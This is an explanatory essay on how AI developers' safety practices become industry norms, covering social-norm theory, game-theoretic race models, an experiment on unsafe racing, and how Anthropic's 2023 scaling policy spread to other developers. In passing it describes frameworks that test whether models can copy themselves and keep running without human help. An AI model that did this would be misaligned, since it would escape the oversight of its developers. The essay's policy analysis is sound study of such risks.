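# How individual AI developers' choices become industry norms, and the role of profit and accountability

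## What counts as an industry norm among AI developers

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a policy setting out the safeguards it would have to put in place if its models had dangerous capabilities. It was the first policy of its kind, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. By then California had passed a law requiring such policies from the largest developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

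Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, decide for themselves how to test a model before release, what to publish about the results, which uses to refuse and who can stop a launch. Some of these decisions become precedents, not in the legal sense but in the sense that other companies cite or follow them when making their own. Only a few precedents spread far enough to become industry norms.

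We need a definition to tell which is which, because people use "norm", "standard" and "best practice" loosely. For example, in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, the state's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made frontier safety frameworks (policies like Anthropic's) "an industry best practice". That leaves open whether any of those developers acted because of the others.

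### Three tests

A practice is an industry norm if several developers follow it, partly because others do, and a developer that breaks it is worse off for doing so.

Counting the developers that follow a practice is easier than establishing whether the practice is a norm. Work by philosophers and social scientists on norms among people helps with the second task, and it applies fairly well to companies. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) argues that people follow a social norm on the condition that they think others follow it and think those others believe everyone should. On this account, a developer publishes its safety tests because it expects rivals to publish theirs and expects criticism if it doesn't. If either expectation disappears, the developer may stop publishing.

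Excuses can reveal this conditional attitude. Bicchieri points out that "nobody else pays" is an understandable reason for not paying one's dues but no defence for an atrocity, because moral rules hold whatever other people do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the company cited collective action problems, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by leaving the burden to the rest. This is the excuse of a company that might pause if others would, since one that saw pausing as an unconditional duty could not have used it.

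The penalty for breaching a norm can be informal. Individuals face shaming, ridicule or ostracism. For a company, the equivalents are bad press, a lost contract, a resignation or an awkward legislative hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises an argument by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood that norms differ from merely shared practices because they let people hold one another to account.

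Publishing a safety framework passes all three tests, though some more clearly than others. Twelve companies had published one. It is fairly safe to infer that they did so partly because of one another, since sixteen developers signed the same voluntary commitment to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, each knowing that the others were signing too. The documents are also similar. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compared the twelve and found that most deal with the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

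Only some of the companies that had signed had frameworks, and it is hard to name anything the others lost beyond some credit with the governments they had promised. By 2025 this was therefore a real norm, but a poorly enforced and narrow one. Developers had come to expect one another to have a framework, but they expected much less about its contents. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk, Microsoft to carry out further review and add safeguards, and Nvidia to get approval from an independent committee. Developers also keep rewriting their frameworks. The references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) list Anthropic's policy at version 3.4 in July 2026 and Meta's, under a new name, at version 2.1 in October 2026.

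Outside audits against a common standard don't count as an industry norm. Such an audit would check whether a company had done what its own framework committed it to do, as accountants check a set of books. Many researchers want this, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits and few outside assessments of any kind. A developer that goes without one is doing what its rivals do, so it is at no competitive disadvantage. Strong opinions about what companies should do are not enough to make a norm. In Bicchieri's reading of the psychological research, people reliably act on a belief about right conduct only when they think their group shares it and acts on it.

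### Laws, habits and shared causes

A norm differs from a law in that no state writes it, specifies whom it binds or fixes a penalty, and usually nobody can say when it began. Practices among AI developers are easier to date, often to the month, because there are few developers and they put things in writing. A law and a norm can call for the same practice without covering all the same developers. California, for example, requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in over $500 million the year before. A smaller company that publishes one anyway is following a norm or its own judgement.

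Habits are harder to separate from norms because they can look identical from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does, but not because others do it. Suppose a developer filters harmful content out of its model's answers only because unfiltered answers would lose it customers, and would continue even if every rival stopped. Filtering is then a habit for that company, even if every developer does it.

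Conventions also differ from norms, because following a convention is in everyone's immediate interest, like driving on the same side of the road. Developers call the document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards a "system card" or "model card", and using the common name has no downside for them. Norms matter when developers are tempted to do otherwise, such as when they would rather leave an embarrassing test result out of the card.

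Firms can also act alike because each is reacting to the same event. During 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Rival models tend to improve at a similar pace, so each company may have got a worrying result from its own tests and acted on it independently. Dates alone can't show whether the companies imitated one another. Better evidence of imitation would be an internal document that cites a rival's decision, or a company that adopts a safeguard before its own tests show a need for it, or one that drops a safeguard soon after a competitor does. In the 2025 case both explanations probably hold: the test results prompted the companies to act, and frameworks they had partly modelled on one another determined how they responded.

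Bad practices can also become norms, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how this could happen. Each time companies release a generation of models without a catastrophe, they loosen their standard of what is safe enough for the next, and stricter standards become harder to argue for even as the models become more capable. If developers then point to each other's launches to justify their own, light testing becomes the norm, and a company that tests for longer loses time against its competitors.

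### How organisations grow alike

Organisations in the same field tend to become more alike, even when they compete and have good reasons to stand out, and even while the people running them are trying to change them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) attributed this to three processes they called coercive, mimetic and normative.

Coercive change comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, especially the state, but also funders and large customers. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps them comply with a binding law.

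Mimetic change is imitation under uncertainty. When nobody knows what works, copying a respected competitor is quicker than developing a new approach and easier to defend if things go wrong. No one has a proven method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and one developer after another has adopted the if-then commitment, which requires safeguards Y if a model turns out to have capability X.

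Change is called "normative" here when it spreads through a profession. People with similar training read the same papers and move between employers, taking with them a shared idea of how the work should be done. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, helped Anthropic develop its 2023 policy. Later in the month the policy came out, METR published a broader proposal for policies of the same type.

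Only some of the similarity among AI developers amounts to an industry norm. Companies that obey the same regulator can behave almost identically without sharing a norm, because each might comply even if the others did not. When a company imitates a rival, by contrast, the rival's behavior is its reason for acting. Professional standards fall somewhere in between, since an engineer may insist on a test because peers at other companies would think less of a team that skipped it, or just because she believes in the test.

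Developers' reasons for adopting a practice can also change as it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes a life cycle for norms between states that also fits AI developers: a norm emerges, cascades through a group, and is then internalised, with different motives at each stage. The first company to publish a safety framework may have done so from conviction, and the tenth because people had begun to notice that it didn't have one. Safety frameworks have roughly reached the cascade stage, but probably few developers have internalised them to the point where they no longer weigh whether to comply.

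### Profit and accountability

Strictly, profit is revenue minus costs. A developer deciding whether to delay a launch has to consider expected profit, which takes into account future sales, market share and investors' willingness to fund the next model. Accountability is the ability of someone outside a decision to demand reasons for it and to impose consequences. Both are necessary, so someone who reads in a system card that a model failed a test but can't do anything about it isn't holding the developer accountable, and neither is a customer who leaves without asking for reasons.

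Profit can both lower and raise safety standards. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* points to safety researchers who left several frontier companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety. But where buyers can tell which product is safer, that product may well earn more. A bank that wants a model to answer its customers, for example, will avoid one that leaks their data. Bengio and colleagues also note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back adoption.

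Profit gives developers much less reason to protect people who aren't their customers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss, and the developer's paying customers may never notice. Economists call such a loss an externality. The sociologist James Coleman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thought that norms emerge in just these situations, to regulate activities that harm other people. But they don't emerge automatically, and the hospital isn't one of the developers whose expectations of one another make up the norm.

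Accountable bodies can choose badly. The American aviation regulator answers to Congress, yet it let Boeing certify much of the 737 MAX itself. After two crashes, congressional investigators identified this self-certification as a central institutional cause, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that frontier AI also relies on self-certification by default. Bengio and colleagues write that legislators face a dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. It also matters to whom a body is accountable. A company board can be fully accountable to shareholders who want an earlier launch.

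### The developers and those who can press them

The twelve companies with frameworks in the comparison by Bengio and colleagues are a reasonable group of developers to consider. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, which owns Facebook, has released many of its models for anyone to download. Microsoft and Amazon build models and also rent computing power to other developers, Nvidia designs AI chips, and Elon Musk founded xAI. The other four are smaller in this field: Cohere in Canada, the American start-up Magic, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese developer is among the twelve, but seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

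Investors can withhold further funding and, depending on how the company is set up, vote on who runs it. Some of these investors are AI developers themselves. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both put billions into Anthropic. Customers can switch to a rival, a threat that gives a large firm or government department real influence but gives one person with a monthly subscription very little. Courts can award damages or order a company to change its conduct, but only if someone with standing brings a case. Governments can write rules, investigate companies, and buy or refuse to buy their products.

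Most of these outsiders work with poor information. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, and an investor or a judge often knows less. Staff are better informed because they see the test results and the arguments over release dates. They can object, resign or go public, but they risk losing their jobs if they speak out, which is why California's law extends protections for whistleblowers.

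## Why a company copies a rival's safeguard or undercuts it

Suppose two developers both test each new model for an extra month before releasing it, and each is deciding whether to continue. The extra month costs money, and if only one company skips it, that company will reach customers first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to work out what each company will do.

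In this illustration, two rival companies each get an invented score that stands for profit over the next few years. If both keep the safeguard, each gets 3. If both undercut it, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and accidents put customers off both products. If only one undercuts it, that company gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| The company's score | Rival keeps | Rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|
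| Company keeps | 3 | 0 |
| Company undercuts | 4 (2 in the second game below) | 1 |

If its rival keeps the safeguard, a company gets 3 points by keeping it too and 4 by undercutting. If the rival undercuts, the company gets 0 by keeping the safeguard and 1 by undercutting. Undercutting is a point better either way, so the company doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons in the same way, so both undercut and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the safeguard. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both managements may prefer the safer outcome, but they won't reach it if they choose by these payoffs.

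If a company that undercuts alone loses 2 points, perhaps because a large customer leaves or the press compares it unfavourably with its rival, its score falls from 4 to 2, and its best choice now depends on the rival. If the rival keeps its safeguard with probability p, keeping is worth 3p on average, since the company gets 3 if the rival also keeps and nothing otherwise. Undercutting is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, since the company gets 2 if the rival keeps and 1 otherwise. Keeping is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, so the company should keep its safeguard if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

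This second game has two stable outcomes. When both companies keep the safeguard, a company that dropped it alone would reduce its payoff from 3 to 2. When both undercut, a company that restored it alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. Game theorists call each outcome a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. Which one the companies end up in depends on their beliefs about each other, because the payoffs alone don't determine it. If a rumour lowers a company's estimate of p from 60% to 40%, it will drop the safeguard even though the safeguard's cost hasn't changed.

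Copying a rival's safeguard and undercutting it can come from the same policy of doing whatever the rival seems likely to do. Bicchieri finds this conditional attitude behind social norms, and some developers have written it into safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor does.

### Who pays the penalty

A larger penalty for undercutting alone makes a company willing to keep its safeguard even when it is less sure that its rival will. If the penalty is d points, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1/d, so with a penalty of 4, keeping the safeguard is worthwhile once the rival is more than 25% likely to keep its own. The threshold never reaches zero, because the penalty applies only to a lone undercutter. If both companies undercut, each still gets 1 point, and neither gains by restoring the safeguard first. Public criticism probably works like this, because a company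 attracts less of it when its competitors have done the same thing.

The result changes if every company that undercuts faces a penalty, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 2, each company gets −1 if both undercut, but a company that keeps the safeguard while its rival undercuts gets 0. Keeping the safeguard is then the best choice whatever a company believes about its rival, and this is the main thing an enforced law can add to a norm.

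Playing the game repeatedly can also help companies keep the safeguard. Suppose they play the first game, which has no penalty, every quarter. Each keeps the safeguard until the other undercuts, and then undercuts in every later quarter. A company that undercuts first gains 1 point that quarter and loses 2 in every quarter after that. Keeping the safeguard is worthwhile if the company values next quarter's profit at least a third as much as this quarter's. A company that needs a successful launch to raise its next round of funding may not value it that much. The threat of retaliation also works only if the rival would notice the undercutting.

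### What makes cooperation on safety likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then working at OpenAI, list five factors that help companies out of this kind of trap in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They don't use a payoff table, but each factor matches one of the five quantities in the example. High trust raises p, the probability that the rival keeps its safeguard. Shared upside raises the 3 that each company gets when both keep their safeguards, and shared downside lowers the 1 that each gets when both undercut. Low exposure raises the 0 that a company gets when it keeps its safeguard and its rival undercuts. Low advantage lowers the 4 that a company gets when it undercuts and its rival doesn't.

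OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives examples from other industries. Advantage is low for a company that makes USB connectors, which has little to gain by departing from the standard because its product wouldn't fit most devices. Exposure was low when the European Union required lead-free solder, because manufacturers that complied had little to fear from rivals that didn't and so couldn't sell there. The example of shared downside is the nuclear power industry, which set up and paid for its own private regulator after the accident at Three Mile Island.

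Some of these examples carry over to AI better than others. A connector that breaks the standard fails as soon as someone plugs it in, whereas a model whose developer skipped a month of testing works just as well for the customer, at least at first. Low advantage is therefore hard to get in AI unless someone checks the testing. Shared downside seems more promising, since one serious accident could bring regulation or public distrust on every developer.

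Askell and colleagues accept that companies already have reasons to be careful, including customers, lawsuits and regulators. They think these reasons are weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Their case also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may be false. Later entrants can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better than the pioneer. If that holds for AI, the 4 in the table is too high and companies have less reason to hurry.

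They assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. Other motives rarely push against safety, so the assumption gives something like a worst case. They also warn that it can be self-fulfilling. In the second game, a company that expects its rivals to pursue only short-term profit will lower its estimate of p and may drop a safeguard it would have liked to keep.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. It rejects the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that people overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks to the racer itself, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. This last point matters because the argument that undercutting is always the better choice holds the rival's choice fixed.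 If one company's launch changes what its rival does next, the relevant comparison may be between 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual undercutting.

### Models of a race

In reality, more than two developers compete, and each chooses how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

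A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. For companies, e is high in a market where the winner takes nearly all the profit.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI works, which happens with probability s, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But the AI is also more likely to fail in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, each wins one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

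With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity (e) = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If there are only two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information about capabilities raises the risk. In the two-team example, it rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up. When capabilities are public, the leader gives up more safety the closer the second team is. More teams usually add to the danger too, but if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because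 the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that there is one prize, that each team decides once, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster is equally bad for every firm. Most harm from AI so far has fallen less evenly. When a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, the user and perhaps the developer suffer, and a rival may even gain customers.

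*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and the catastrophe risk that comes with AGI rises.

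The model also has a critical market size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and a rival's project carries a 20% risk of one. A firm that stays out has an expected result of −20. If it joins, the risk rises to 22%, but it has a 50% chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected result is then −22 plus 3.9, or about −18. Joining is better for the firm, even though it still expects a loss and has made a catastrophe more likely for everyone.

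In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because those firms can spend more on safety as well as capability. In that case, restricting computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI down, could increase risk.

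A company can also help by making a credible promise to go more slowly and invest more in safety, because its rivals should then slow down too. This couldn't happen in the first game above, where undercutting was best whatever the rival did. It happens here because speed is a matter of degree, and a firm has less reason to hurry when its rival is going slower. A promise that the company can quietly withdraw gives its rivals little reason to respond.

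Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that the model also bears on companies' calls for regulation, which are not necessarily public-spirited. Common rules can be good for profits when they relieve every firm of the pressure to keep pace. That is plausible, but not every such call is a good one, because rules can also keep smaller competitors out. The model's case for fewer firms also calls for caution, because it concerns the risk of catastrophe, and a market with two or three developers would give customers and governments fewer alternatives if one of them behaved badly.

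In both of these race models, firms make their decisions once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

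If the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is for both firms to race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning that the firms hold back to let safety catch up. In between, both are equilibria, as in the second game. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so self-interest can sometimes produce restraint without a government. In the middle range, though, the same firms facing the same danger might either race or hold back.

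Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that races are safer when teams don't know each other's strength, but they model a single decision, in which that knowledge only helps a team judge how much safety to give up. In the long contest that Fudenberg and Koh model, it also lets a team respond to cheating. Frontier developers release one model after another, so their situation is probably closer to the long contest. Even so, publishing evidence that a company is keeping its safeguards is safer than publishing evidence that it is about to overtake a rival.

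### An experiment with paid participants

All these models make assumptions about how decision-makers respond to incentives, and few people have tested those assumptions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested them in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Their task comes from a family of models that includes the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022). In that model, unsafe developers move faster but risk losing everything, and strategies that earn more spread through a population. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, it spreads when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though the developers would do better as a group if all were safe.

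Fernández Domingos and Han put people in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each. Whoever was ahead at the end won a £2 prize, which the players split if they tied. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

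The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, and they expected people with a greater general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to play less safely. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both risk levels.

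This is surprising, because the two groups had very different incentives. Suppose a participant and her opponent will each play either safe or unsafe throughout. The expected payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han calculate imply that at 60% risk, she should play safe only if her opponent is at least 68% likely to. At 90% risk, a 3% chance is enough. Participants hardly seem to have noticed the difference, which is a reason to doubt that people in races calculate as the models require.

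The 10% group did play unsafe more often, 64% of the time. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and about two thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. In the regressions, which control for nationality and other traits, the level of risk had no significant effect.

The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, where researchers look for patterns they hadn't predicted and are more likely to find some by chance. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe when their opponent had just done so. For a participant whose own last choice was safe and who was at the average position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest model). If that participant were otherwise equally likely to choose either, the chance of choosing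 unsafe would rise from 50% to about 65%.

The estimate is uncertain, and its standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.3 to 2.7 for the odds ratio. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline. In an analysis of that type, the coefficient is 0.282, for an odds ratio of 1.3, and is just short of the usual level of statistical significance. An opponent's unsafe move probably does encourage unsafe play, but perhaps by less than the main estimate.

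The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe, a participant who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the model leaves out the participant's first-round choice. When the participant had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment gives only modest support for the idea that companies cut corners when they fall behind, though they may well do so.

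### Can pairs of volunteers stand for companies?

The volunteers could win £2 in about twenty minutes, while a frontier developer has billions of dollars at stake, as well as a board, lawyers and safety staff who can object. The volunteers couldn't talk to their opponents, make promises or appeal to a regulator, and they would never meet those opponents again. Each faced only one rival, but a real developer watches several and might follow the most cautious or the most reckless.

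The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people less safe, because every participant had a competitor and there was no comparison group working alone. An unsafe choice could ruin only the winner who had made it. Volunteers who took that risk with their own money might have been more or less careful if the loss had fallen on strangers, as it often would with AI.

The finding about opponents deserves more weight than the others because it fits a larger body of evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments often copy their opponent's last move. A manager who hears that a rival has cut its testing may react much as a volunteer does, but managers have more time to think, and their staff can argue for waiting. The experiment is a reason to look for matching in developers' records, but it doesn't show how common matching is there.

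Companies also know much less about each other's choices than the volunteers did. After every round, the volunteers saw what their opponent had chosen and how much risk it had built up. A developer can see when a rival launches but usually not which tests the rival skipped to meet that date, so it may cut its own testing to match a shortcut the rival never took, or fail to notice a real one.

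## How Anthropic's 2023 safety policy spread to other developers

Rivals can read a company's published policies more easily than they can find out how long it tests its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. About eighteen months later, eleven other developers had published frameworks of the same general type.

### How the policy worked

Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 was for models that obviously pose no such risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2 and other companies' best models at level 2 because they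 showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but didn't yet add much to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

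Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely having a model, since someone might steal it. They had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model of that level. Deployment measures dealt with the danger of people using the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At level 3, containment meant security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), and that even a state would find the theft expensive. Deployment required, among other things, that leading experts fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model after trying for dozens of hours on each type of threat.

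Anthropic promised to test a model every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any advances in method. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could reach at most four times that level by the next, which still left some margin.

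If a test gave a warning and the next level's containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume after putting the measures in place, or after concluding that the test was too sensitive and writing a better one. Rewriting a test meant changing the policy, which the board had to approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can elect some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

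The policy let Anthropic substantially loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's AI project was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote added that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk against which it judged its own models.

The idea came from METR, which was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the Center's framework had "inspired our approach". A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what any such policy should contain:

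- limits, meaning the test results that would make it unsafe to continue
- the protections needed until then
- a testing procedure
- a response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, including ways for outsiders to check and criticise

METR hoped that more than one developer would have "a reasonably strong initial RSP" within a few months. It expected that voluntary policies would not be enough on their own and saw them partly as practice for regulation.

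### From one policy to twelve

Meanwhile, the British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for the start of November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched formal engagement in early September. That month she asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas for them to cover, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". This meant deciding in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and how dangerous a model would have to be before the company slowed down or paused.

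Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published their replies on 27 October. In its reply, OpenAI (2023) announced it was developing a Preparedness Framework and said it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model can become much more capable without a significant increase in scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, ninety days after Anthropic's policy.

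Google DeepMind took longer, announcing its version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) on 17 May 2024, almost eight months after Anthropic's. In its account of the policy's influence, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both rivals had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI but understates how long Google DeepMind took. The account also leaves out a second international summit, held in Seoul the week after DeepMind's announcement. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss its framework there.

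Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when the Seoul summit opened on 21 May, and four more joined later. According to the UK Government, the signatories agreed to publish frameworks for handling the most severe risks, including misuse, before the next summit. They also agreed to stop developing or deploying any model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently address. Signing required little new from companies that already had a framework, and OpenAI said that day that the commitments matched "steps we have already taken".

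METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cohere's framework and a draft of xAI's date from February 2025, the month of the next summit, in Paris. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve frameworks, though several of the twenty signatories still had none.

### What the others copied

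METR took the elements that the first three frameworks had in common and looked for them in the other nine. METR repeated the exercise in December 2025, with these results:

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Developers without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 | None |
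| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Schedule for testing | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Oversight of the policy | 10 | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | 12 | None |

These counts probably make the frameworks look more alike than they are. METR looked for features it already knew, and it counted a framework as having an element whether the wording was strict or vague. The oversight row, for example, includes frameworks that only state an intention. Cohere's framework deals mainly with risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, so it has little in common with a policy about pandemics and self-copying models.

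Even OpenAI's framework, the closest in time to Anthropic's, had a different structure. It scored a model separately on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if every score was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if every score was high or below. DeepMind also set separate levels for each capability. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* contrasts this with Anthropic's levels, which were based on a broader assessment of the model.

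OpenAI's written commitments were stricter than Anthropic's in some ways. OpenAI promised to test after every twofold increase in effective compute, while Anthropic allowed a fourfold increase. OpenAI also promised independent third-party audits of its test results, which Anthropic's eight procedural commitments didn't include. But OpenAI's advisory group or management would decide how often the audits happened, and one of its worked examples includes the assumption that "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

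The companies also gave the final decision to different people. Anthropic required its board to approve changes to the policy and to receive the test results. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate made decisions by default. A safety group could advise on those decisions but not block them, and the board could reverse them. By February 2025, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved, according to the company's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). Neither company's original policy gave an outsider a veto.

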